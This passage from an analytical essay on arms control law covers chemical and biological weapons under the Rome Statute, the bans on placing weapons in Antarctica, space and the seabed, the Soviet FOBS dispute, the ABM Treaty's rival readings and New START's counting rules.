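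Lawyers dispute whether the original Rome Statute covers chemical weapons. Its drafters considered an explicit ban on chemical and biological weapons but dropped it, because the nuclear powers would not accept wording that might cover nuclear weapons and some other states refused to outlaw only the weapons that poorer countries could afford. Heller argues in *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that judges cannot read back into the text what states deliberately took out, and that doing so would make powerful states outside the court even less likely to join. Others, including the Oxford lawyer Dapo Akande, reply that the clause on "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" plainly describes chemical weapons.

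The second reading is more convincing. The phrase comes from the Geneva Protocol, which everyone understood to cover mustard gas and chlorine, and it is hard to see what else the clause would punish. When the Czech Republic accepted the 2010 amendment, it stated that it interprets the gas clause in line with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The drafting history is a stronger argument on biological weapons, and the parties thought it worth adding a separate crime for them in 2017.

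### Which soldiers the new crimes reach

An amendment to the Rome Statute's list of war crimes takes effect only for the parties that accept it, one year after each does so. Of about 125 parties to the statute, 49 had accepted the 2010 amendment as of May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute*. Britain and France had not accepted it. The 2017 amendment on biological weapons had 30 parties in July 2026, according to lagen.nu's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017). Poland accepted it that month, and it will apply to Poland from 8 July 2027, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to Article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2026).

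The 2017 negotiations were difficult, even though the new crimes matched bans in existing treaties. Belgium had also proposed a crime of using anti-personnel mines, but the proposal lacked support. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2017) notes that some delegations still doubted the need for new weapons crimes, and that one dissociated itself from the decision. Some governments were not convinced that all of these acts were already crimes under custom. Akande's *Customary International Law and the Addition of New War Crimes* (2018) points out that the parties had described the 2010 crimes as reflecting custom but did not describe the 2017 crimes this way. Akande thinks few people would doubt that using biological weapons is a crime under custom.

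Custom matters here because the court can sometimes try people whose governments never joined it. If the Security Council refers a war to the court afterwards, a defendant can object that his conduct was not a crime when he committed it, unless custom already made it one. Officials also normally have immunity abroad for official acts. Akande argues that they lose this immunity for crimes under international law, but not for crimes that exist only in a treaty their state never accepted.

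Suppose a Russian officer released anthrax in Ukraine, which accepted the Rome Statute's biological weapons amendment in October 2024. Russia is not a party to the statute, but the International Criminal Court may try anyone who commits one of the original war crimes on a party's territory. A party that rejects an amendment, however, is exempt from it, along with its nationals. According to the preamble to the 2017 resolution, the same principle applies to countries outside the statute, such as Russia.

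Heller argues in *Why the New Weapons Amendments (Should) Apply to Non-States Parties* (Opinio Juris) that this sentence has no legal effect because the judges must apply the statute, which contains no such exemption. When the parties wanted to exempt outsiders from prosecution for aggression, they wrote that into the statute. He also finds the exemption absurd, since under it the officer could be prosecuted for using poison gas but not germs.

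A defence lawyer would reply that the parties present adopted the preamble by consensus and that treaty law treats a preamble as context for interpreting the text. Heller, who had relied on the drafters' intentions in the dispute about gas, has some sympathy for this argument but expects judges to follow the text. Akande sees a practical benefit in the exemption, which avoids the problem of immunity. No court has decided the question.

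The ICC has not prosecuted anyone for the Ghouta attack because Syria was not a party to its statute, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral in 2014. EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* describes national investigations and trials of Syrian crimes, and names France, Germany and Sweden among the countries that might prosecute chemical attacks. In July 2025 France's highest court cancelled an arrest warrant for Assad because, when judges issued it, he had immunity as a serving head of state, which he has since lost.

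### Whether custom now forbids possession too

Some lawyers suspect that bans on possessing chemical and biological weapons now bind every state, as bans on using them do. Nearly all states have joined the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, and a treaty with that many parties can create customary law, especially if they include the states most affected. Russia and the United States, which declared the largest stocks of chemical weapons, have destroyed them. None of the four states outside the chemical treaty openly claims a right to chemical weapons. North Korea denies having any, and South Sudan has said that it intends to join. Governments accused of keeping banned weapons deny it, just as governments accused of using them do. It also seems odd for the law to forbid the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances while allowing a state to prepare to use them.

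The Security Council seems to support this view. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, declaring that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and imposing duties on all UN members, whatever treaties they had joined. In 2013 it ordered Syria to give up all its chemical weapons.

Resolution 1540 does not ban states from possessing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires them not to help non-state actors obtain these weapons, to make it illegal for non-state actors to produce or possess them, and to keep secure control of weapons and related materials. *Chemical Weapons and Non-State Actors* quotes the definition of a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so the ban does not cover a state's army. The Council also urged states to join the existing treaties, which suggests that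 it still relied on those treaties to disarm governments.

Resolution 2118 is less clear evidence either way. Its ban on Syria possessing chemical weapons might suggest that Syria was not already forbidden to possess them, but the same sentence also bans use, which custom already prohibited. The resolution does show how a state can lose the right to possess a weapon without joining a treaty that bans it, as Iraq did under a Council order in 1991. Such orders bind the named state through the UN Charter and do not create a rule for others.

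The main difficulty with arguing that bans on possession bind every state is the behaviour of states outside the treaties. In 2012 Syria described its chemical arsenal as a defence against foreign attack, and other governments mostly urged it to join the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than accusing it of already breaking the law. Obama's red line that August concerned moving or using chemical weapons, not possessing them. Egypt has long refused to join the Convention as long as Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes sense as a bargaining position only if Egypt thinks it is still free to refuse. Lorenzat concludes that the Convention may at best have begun to develop a broader customary rule. Fortin's case for a new custom is likewise limited to the clause on use.

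The argument that a ban on possession binds every state is stronger for biological weapons, because for decades no state has openly defended keeping them, even as a deterrent. But most of the states that renounce them are parties to the 1972 Convention, so their statements show that they accept the treaty and do not prove that a rule exists independently of it.

The difference between the two bans would matter most if a party left a treaty. A state may withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawal article preserves the state's other duties under international law and names only one treaty, the Geneva Protocol, which bans use. A state that left and then built an arsenal could therefore argue that it was breaking no rule until it used the weapons.

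## Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, where placing weapons is banned

Between 1959 and 1971 the United States, the Soviet Union and other governments agreed not to place weapons in Antarctica, in outer space or on the seabed, where almost nobody had yet put any. The three treaties prohibit emplacement, which means deploying a weapon in a particular place, but do not limit what a state may build or store at home. Under them, a nuclear warhead that is lawful in a silo in North Dakota would be unlawful in orbit, on the floor of the mid-Pacific or at the South Pole.

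### What each treaty forbids

*The Antarctic Treaty* has the broadest wording. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. The ban covers artillery as well as nuclear arms. Article V also bans all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes such as digging a harbour. Soldiers and military aircraft may support scientific work. The treaty applies south of 60° south latitude but preserves rights on the high seas, so a warship may cross the Southern Ocean.

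Keeping armies out also helped to contain a dispute over territory. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and some of the claims overlap, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023). In 1952 an Argentine party at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of arriving Britons. The treaty froze the claims and barred countries from enforcing them with troops.

Article IV of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967), as printed by NTI, forbids parties to "place in orbit around the Earth" any object carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other manner. The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction", but the Arms Control Association notes that the term is commonly understood to include chemical and biological weapons. The ban does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, such as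 the aircraft cannon that the Soviet Union mounted on its Salyut 3 space station and test-fired in 1975.

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows parties to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, fortifications and manoeuvres there, as well as the testing of any type of weapon. This wording closely follows the Antarctic Treaty. The testing ban does not cover Earth orbit, where a state may lawfully fire a gun.

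The seabed treaty was a compromise between two drafts. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military activity on the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, but from three miles out. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States rejected complete demilitarisation because submarine systems were vital to its defence. The final text banned only weapons of mass destruction, as the United States wanted, and used the Soviet limit of 12 miles.

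The text in NTI's *Seabed Treaty* bars parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or under the seabed, or building structures there "specifically designed for storing, testing or using" them. Even an empty launcher for such weapons is therefore illegal on the ocean floor, though it would be legal in orbit. A coastal state may put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast. The treaty also allows submarines carrying nuclear missiles, which the United States has treated as ships even when they rest on the bottom.

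| Place | Weapons | Forbidden activities | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | All | Any military measure, including bases and weapons tests; all nuclear explosions | Inspection anywhere, at any time |
| Earth orbit | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Placing or stationing | No right to inspect |
| Moon and other celestial bodies | All | Bases, fortifications, manoeuvres, weapons tests; installing weapons of mass destruction | Visits after notice, on a basis of reciprocity |
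| Seabed beyond 12 miles | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Placing the weapons or building structures for them | Observation without interference |

### Who may look

Governments with inspection rights can inspect any part of Antarctica without evidence of a violation or the host's consent. Each party must also announce its expeditions, stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send. Governments could easily accept these rules because there were few stations, and none held secrets comparable to those of a missile base. Dual-use equipment is still difficult to inspect, since an inspector cannot tell by looking at a satellite dish whether it receives weather data, military signals or both.

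Parties to the Seabed Treaty may observe one another's activities on the seabed as long as they do not interfere, according to NTI's *Seabed Treaty*. A government that still has doubts can consult the state concerned and then go to the UN Security Council. Because few countries can examine the deep ocean floor, the treaty lets a party ask another state for help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty*.

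Western governments wanted a system for space like the one in Antarctica. According to FAS's *The Outer Space Treaty*, the Soviet Union opposed this in the late 1950s because it was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch the first satellite. It accepted the 1963 UN resolution on weapons in space only on the understanding that nobody would inspect payloads before launch. By 1966 the United States was equally protective of its satellites. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* reports that American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.

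The Outer Space Treaty has no rule on inspecting another state's satellites in orbit. American lawyers concluded that a state could fly close to a suspicious satellite and look at it, because looking did no harm and a bomb in orbit was not a peaceful activity that others had to respect. The practical difficulties were greater than the legal ones. A memorandum of February 1967 warned that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify, and NASA, when asked about inspections, worried that satellites might be booby-trapped.

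In 1966 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the country could not verify whether weapons of mass destruction were in orbit. The Johnson administration replied that it did not need to find every weapon, because a single one would not upset the strategic balance. It argued that a force large enough to do so would need many launches and much supporting activity, which would be very hard to hide.

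### The Soviet missile that went partly round the Earth

The first dispute over Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty began within a month of the treaty's entry into force on 10 October 1967. On 3 November Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon his department called a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. The LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967) contains a transcript and the internal arguments that followed.

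An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and falls back in an arc. A warhead from the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) enters an orbit only about 160 kilometres up. Roughly 800 kilometres and three minutes from the target, a rocket fires against the direction of travel, and the warhead drops out of orbit. The warhead could pass beneath American early-warning radars or approach from the south, which they did not cover. US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the purpose was to catch bombers on the ground. In exchange for surprise, the Soviet designers accepted much poorer accuracy and a smaller warhead, which he estimated at one to three megatons.

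American intelligence had detected the first tests in December 1965, and Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a State Department memorandum, counted eleven by 8 August 1967. American trackers knew the height, angle and duration of each flight but could not tell from these what the flights were for. On 17 October a memorandum to Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the government's space council, concluded that the Soviets were most likely practising how to bring spacecraft home from the Moon.

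McNamara told reporters that FOBS did not violate the treaty. The Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", he said, and these vehicles came down before completing a circuit. Welsh pointed out the next day that Article IV does not contain the words "full orbit". In his view a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, whatever happens to it later.

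Welsh was right about the physics. The speed needed for a circular orbit is

v = √(GM / r)

where GM, which measures the strength of the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s² and r is the distance from the Earth's centre. At a height of 160 kilometres, r is about 6,531 kilometres, so v is 7.8 kilometres per second and one circuit takes 88 minutes. The Soviet test vehicles had a period of 87.8 minutes. They were in orbit and would have stayed there for at least another circuit if their rockets had not fired. McNamara's test also makes the legality of a flight depend on something that has not yet happened. He admitted that the same weapon could go round several times before coming down, in which case it would break the agreement.

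Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, offered a better defence of the same conclusion. There was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads, and Article IV bans objects "carrying nuclear weapons", not the development or testing of rockets able to carry them. Welsh agreed with this but disagreed with Keeny about an armed FOBS. Keeny thought the negotiators had meant to stop states from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, and that a FOBS was better understood as a kind of intercontinental missile. He also advised officials to play down the distinction between one circuit and several, because they had not decided how to respond if the Soviets tested an unarmed weapon that made several.

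The State Department told American embassies in a cable that month that even a test with a live warhead would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. It added that the treaty would not stop the United States from building its own FOBS. A West German official had already asked why Washington was so eager to clear the Soviets.

*Bombs in orbit* attributes this eagerness mainly to President Johnson's need for Soviet cooperation to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* argues instead that the administration was preserving the Outer Space Treaty's true meaning. It extends the argument to weapons that complete several orbits, provided a state launches them only in war. The table compares the three readings.

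| Reading | Test without a warhead | Armed, down within one circuit | Armed, down after several circuits | Armed and parked in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | Lawful | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| McNamara and the State Department | Lawful | Lawful | Violation | Violation |
| The Space Review's essay on FOBS | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if launched in war | Violation |

Welsh's reading fits the words best. Article IV contains no exception for war, and ordinary missiles do not need one, because they never enter orbit. But the American government adopted McNamara's reading, and the Soviet Union made the same argument, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. The Soviet Union first deployed the missile in 1968, in 18 launchers at its Tyura-Tam test range in Kazakhstan. The ban is probably narrower because the two leading space powers shared this reading.

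### How SALT II closed the gap, for a while

The two governments banned FOBS by prohibiting steps that come before placing a weapon in orbit. In the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty, SALT II, signed in June 1979, each side undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems for placing weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit. The text published by FAS adds "including fractional orbital missiles", which treats a fractional orbit as a kind of orbit, as Welsh had done.

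The Soviets had to eliminate 12 of the 18 launchers within eight months and could convert the other six for testing ordinary missiles. A neighbouring clause banned missile launchers on the seabed, including the strip near the coast that the 1971 treaty had left open to the coastal state. Verification was no stronger than before, since each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors. But the ban on testing meant that both sides could look for tests, so finding a violation no longer required knowing whether a payload was nuclear.

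SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021), President Reagan ended the American commitment in 1986, citing Soviet violations. The Soviet Union had retired its orbital missiles by then. The START treaty of 1991 renewed the ban on such systems, but it expired in 2009, and its replacement, New START, did not include the ban.

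In 2018 President Putin presented the Sarmat, a heavy missile shown in a Russian video attacking by way of the South Pole. The United States accused Russia that day of violating a different treaty but did not mention Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. In 2021 China sent a hypersonic glider most of the way round the world and said it was testing a reusable spacecraft. There was similar uncertainty about Soviet tests in 1967.

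### The Russian satellite and the vetoed resolution

In February 2024 the White House said Russia was developing a weapon to attack satellites, and American officials later said it would be a satellite carrying a nuclear device. They did not claim that Russia had launched one. Putin replied that Russia had always opposed putting nuclear weapons in space.

Once in orbit, such a satellite would violate Article IV on all three readings in the table. But the treaty does not forbid building one, and it is lawful to keep a ground-based nuclear weapon for attacking satellites. The United States did so in the 1960s, with nuclear-armed Thor rockets on a Pacific island.

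On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the Security Council. It repeated the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons specifically designed to go there. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, asked why Russia would veto a rule it claimed to follow.

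Russia answered that the draft merely repeated existing law and ignored other weapons in space. The complaint about repetition was weak, because the passage on development would have extended the rule to an earlier stage. Russia had a stronger case on other weapons, since it and China had proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. The amendment failed with seven votes for and seven against, and a similar Russian draft failed by the same margin in May.

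Much of the American suspicion concerned Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Russia said it was testing how electronics withstand radiation. Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, replied that few other satellites used the region and that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia had described. American officials did not allege that this satellite carried a nuclear weapon, and no government has publicly reported finding one in orbit.

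### Missile defences in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty allows interceptors in orbit if they destroy missiles by collision or with conventional explosives. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned them until the United States withdrew in 2002. A nuclear interceptor stationed in orbit would be illegal, as the State Department concluded in June 1967 after the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was considering one.

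President Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors in January 2025, as part of a system later called Golden Dome, and the Space Force awarded the first prototype contracts in November. Russia and China say the plan would turn space into a battlefield. A treaty they first proposed in 2008 would ban placing any weapon in space. The United States has objected that nobody could verify the treaty and that it would not cover missiles that attack satellites from the ground, which Russia and China have both tested. The same objections apply to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which the United States accepted.

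### Why the bans have held

No party has openly stationed weapons in defiance of any of the three treaties. States gave up little by joining, because none had to dismantle an arsenal and the forbidden places were poor sites for weapons. Bombs in orbit are expensive to maintain, pass over their targets only at certain times and are exposed to attack. A fixed launcher on the seabed is inferior to a submarine, which can move. FOBS did briefly offer some military advantage, and the United States and the Soviet Union interpreted the Outer Space Treaty as not covering it.

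The rules had some effect of their own. The Joint Chiefs had sought an exemption for nuclear missile defences in orbit, but Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty did not include one. In 2024 Russia denied that it planned to put a nuclear weapon in space, rather than giving the year's notice needed to leave the treaty. The Antarctic ban probably achieved the most, since rival claimants had already fired warning shots there.

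### Launching a banned payload on a permitted rocket

Because the treaties do not restrict the weapons themselves, a state that wants to break the ban on weapons in orbit already has most of what it needs. The Soviet FOBS was a modified version of an existing missile, and McNamara said the United States could begin developing its own at any time and deploy it fairly quickly. A government with warheads and space rockets would need to adapt them to work together, which might take months. Article IV would allow it to do this in secret. The violation would begin only at launch, about ten minutes before the rocket reached low orbit. Placing weapons in Antarctica or on the seabed would take longer because ships would have to carry the equipment there.

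The Johnson administration answered that only a large force would matter. Such a force would be hard to hide. Suppose Arvia launches disguised bombs and Belland has a 10 per cent chance of recognising each one. A single bomb would probably escape notice, but if Arvia launched 40, one for each of the American bomber bases that McNamara mentioned, Belland's chance of recognising at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5 per cent.

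This reasoning fails for a nuclear weapon aimed at satellites, because a single one could disable many of them. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites over the following months. Thousands more satellites are now in low orbit. Other states would have to identify the weapon before it exploded, and detecting its launch would not be enough. They have tracked the Russian satellite Cosmos 2553 since 2022 and still disagree about its purpose.

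## Missiles and missile defences, where deployment is limited

The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed kept weapons out of places where hardly anyone had put them. By 1970, however, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than a thousand long-range missiles in service, and neither intended to give them all up. Over the next forty years they tried several kinds of treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let each side keep a small defence against missiles and banned the kinds that could quickly grow into a large one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the weapons in service but did not limit stored warheads.

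### The ABM Treaty and the danger of a quick build-up

An ABM system shoots down incoming warheads. In 1972 it consisted of radars, launchers and interceptor missiles. Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains why limiting this defence could make both countries safer. The certainty of retaliation deterred each country from attacking the other, and a country that feared its retaliation might fail would build more missiles to get through the defence.

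The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect missile silos, but shut it down within months of activating it in October 1975 because it gave too little protection for its cost.

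A hundred interceptors could not protect a country against thousands of warheads. The greater risk was that one side would secretly prepare a larger system and then deploy it quickly. The treaty therefore restricted preparations as well as the finished defence. Neither side could build launchers that reloaded rapidly or give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to hit strategic warheads. Each could put new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be least useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. These radars are the size of large buildings and take years to build, so satellites would photograph them long before the defence worked.

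Mobile systems would give less warning than fixed ones, because a factory could build them indoors and an army could field them quickly. Article V of the ABM Treaty, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces it, commits each side "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Either side could develop and test fixed land-based systems at agreed test ranges holding no more than 15 launchers in total.

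### Why development began at field testing

Like the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, the ABM Treaty bans development without defining where it begins. But Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation that negotiated it, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban would apply from the point where "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working assembly built to test whether the parts work together. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quotes this testimony, although it argues for a much looser reading of the treaty.

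According to the Arms Control Association, the ban started at field testing because neither country could verify what the other did behind closed doors. A field test needs an outdoor range and usually a target in flight, both of which other countries can observe. An earlier threshold would also have been unequal, because Congress and the press would probably have exposed secret American laboratory work on a forbidden weapon, and the Soviet Union had no comparable legislature or press.

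After President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would seek a defence against ballistic missiles, Soviet leaders tried to move the line drawn in 1972. Reagan's programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In early 1985 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that Moscow wanted limits on research too. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, he conceded that a ban on writing papers inside a laboratory would be hard to verify. He suggested that a ban on research might begin with outdoor testing, which others could verify. This was close to the 1972 line, but in the talks that followed his negotiators proposed banning scientific research outright.

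The threshold left plenty of room for work on forbidden systems. The Reagan administration reasoned that Article V covered "components", so it could field-test a part that was too weak or incomplete to count as one. In *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) counted thirteen such projects under way. One put an infrared telescope on a Boeing 767 to follow warheads through space, but the telescope had to fall short of the performance a working defence would need. A sensor in orbit was allowed to observe objects there but not to track a missile for interception. The Soviet Union could see that an aircraft was carrying a telescope but would have found it hard to tell how good the telescope was.

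### The two readings of 1985

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts", such as lasers. The announcement surprised even the secretary of state, George Shultz. After protests from Congress and the allies, Shultz said on 14 October that the new reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would follow the old one.

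People called the old reading narrow, because it permitted less, and the new one broad. They differed over one category of weapon.

| Type of ABM system | Develop and test, narrow reading | Develop and test, broad reading | Deploy, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed at test ranges | One site |
| 1972 technology, mobile or in space | Banned | Banned | Banned |
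| New technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |
| New technology, mobile or in space | Banned | Allowed | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty |

The dispute was over two passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D, an annex, deals with ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that might appear in future. Under it, the parties would discuss specific limits on such systems to uphold the ban on deployment.

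Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the best argument for the broad reading. If Article II already covered lasers, he argued, the treaty already banned their deployment and Statement D would be redundant. Lawyers try to avoid readings that make a clause redundant. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, rejects Sofaer's conclusion but notes that Sofaer called the traditional definition "plausible" and objected mainly to this consequence. Holmes and Weinrod add that Statement D mentions only deployment, whereas the drafters wrote "develop" and "test" elsewhere to ban those too.

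Supporters of the broad reading also cited the ban on launchers that reload rapidly as evidence. Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose findings appear in McConnell (1987), *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, pointed out that the clause does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. This suggests that the drafters were thinking only of missiles. The staff also stressed that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly resisted explicit limits on future technology.

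The case for the narrow reading begins with the word "currently", which the drafters would not have needed if their list of components was complete. Statement D itself refers to "ABM systems" that work on other principles, so a system could evidently be an ABM system without the parts used in 1972. Statement D also served a purpose under this reading, because the treaty let both sides develop and test lasers at fixed sites on land, and the statement made clear that they could not deploy them without a further agreement. Some overlap remains, but treaties often contain repetition.

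The negotiating record contains stronger evidence. The Americans wanted Article V to mention "other devices" that could do the work of interceptors, launchers and radars. On 15 September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Victor Karpov told them that his own wording made the phrase unnecessary, and he agreed that his wording covered "any type of present or future components", so the Americans dropped the phrase. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) traces the exchange and finds that official statements on both sides fitted the narrow reading until 1985. In 1983 a Soviet general said that the treaty banned defences using lasers and microwave beams.

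The narrow reading is the better one, although its drafters helped cause the confusion. In August 1971 the White House instructed the American delegation to keep the option of testing lasers on land without drawing attention to this loophole. Sofaer doubted that secrecy explained the wording, since the Americans had often mentioned lasers in the talks. *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he also concluded in a 300-page study of 1987 that the Senate had been misled about the treaty before approving it. If he was right, senators thought they were approving a stricter treaty than the one the Soviet Union had signed.

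In 1987 and 1988, Congress settled the matter in practice by refusing to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In May 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the INF Treaty, forbidding any future president to reinterpret that treaty in a way that contradicted what officials had told senators.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the narrow reading held SDI back. Holmes and Weinrod wrote that it prevented realistic tests of the most promising weapons, including small rockets that would ram missiles from orbit. A panel of the American Physical Society thought that exotic weapons needed at least ten more years of research before anyone could judge whether they would work. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the panel's reviewers, thought the narrow reading did not significantly restrain a sound programme. His point holds for lasers and particle beams, but the treaty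 restricted the rockets more because they were closer to being ready.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the end of the treaty

In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood far inside the country and faced across Soviet territory, which the treaty forbade. The Soviet government first claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989. *The ABM Treaty and National Security*, a book that defends the treaty, calls the radar the only Soviet violation and says it was always poorly suited to guiding interceptors. As its drafters intended, the rule on radars made the violation visible during construction, which gave other governments years to object, and the Soviet Union took the radar down.

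The book also argues that the treaty prevented an expensive arms race. In 1972 American intelligence reportedly expected the Soviet Union to have 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980, and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, recalled that Washington had considered building up to 50,000 warheads to overwhelm such a defence. These forecasts may have been too high. By the book's own account, Soviet deployment was already slowing in the late 1960s, and the Senate had approved the first phase of the American system by a single vote.

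By 2001 President George W. Bush wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea, and the ABM Treaty's limits on testing became a problem before its limits on deployment did. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* records that in July a Pentagon review group found that planned tests could violate the treaty. These plans included starting work on a test site in Alaska and using ships' radars to track long-range missiles. Officials promised to postpone or change the tests rather than break the treaty. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

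A US statement from that week, published by the Acronym Institute, describes work the government was waiting to do. The government was testing an interceptor from a warship off Hawaii as a step towards sea-based defences, and planned to shoot down a missile with a laser on an aircraft. The first interceptors reached their silos in Alaska in July 2004, about two years after the treaty ended.

Russia's response to the American withdrawal was mild. The Soviet Union had warned that it would leave the START treaty on offensive missiles if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, but Russia stayed in START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*. It did abandon START II, a later agreement that had never taken effect. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but no threat to Russia, whose missiles could overwhelm a few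 dozen interceptors. In 2018, however, he presented the Sarmat missile and other new weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

### What New START counted

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It set three ceilings, which both countries had to meet by February 2018.

| Ceiling | Limit for each side | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | Each warhead on a deployed long-range missile, plus one for each deployed heavy bomber |
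| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | Land-based missiles on their launchers, submarine missiles in their tubes, and heavy bombers equipped for nuclear weapons |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | The same launchers and bombers, plus empty silos and tubes and bombers out of service |

The ceiling on warheads limited how many each side could fire at short notice. The other two ceilings limited its capacity to load more. Without the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos ready to use when it left the treaty. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but each side had to report where it kept them.

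Earlier treaties counted each missile as carrying a default number of warheads for its type, usually the most it could carry, because neither country would let inspectors look inside. *Deter and Downsize* (Anderson and McDonald, 2017) credits three decades of inspections with making both sides willing to go further. Under New START, each government declared how many warheads every deployed ballistic missile carried, and the other could check.

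Each side could inspect bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year. After the inspectors arrived and heard the host's figures, they chose one missile. A crew exposed its front section but kept the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Each side could also make up to eight visits a year to sites with only non-deployed launchers and missiles.

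A sample this small could still deter cheating, because the cheater would run a serious risk of being caught for a small gain. Suppose Arvia has 400 missiles and secretly adds two warheads to every tenth one. It gains 80 warheads, about 5 per cent of the permitted total. If Belland picks ten missiles at random in a year, the chance that it opens at least one of the overloaded ones is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

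Bombers were an exception. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so each bomber counted as one warhead, even though a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

### Warheads in storage

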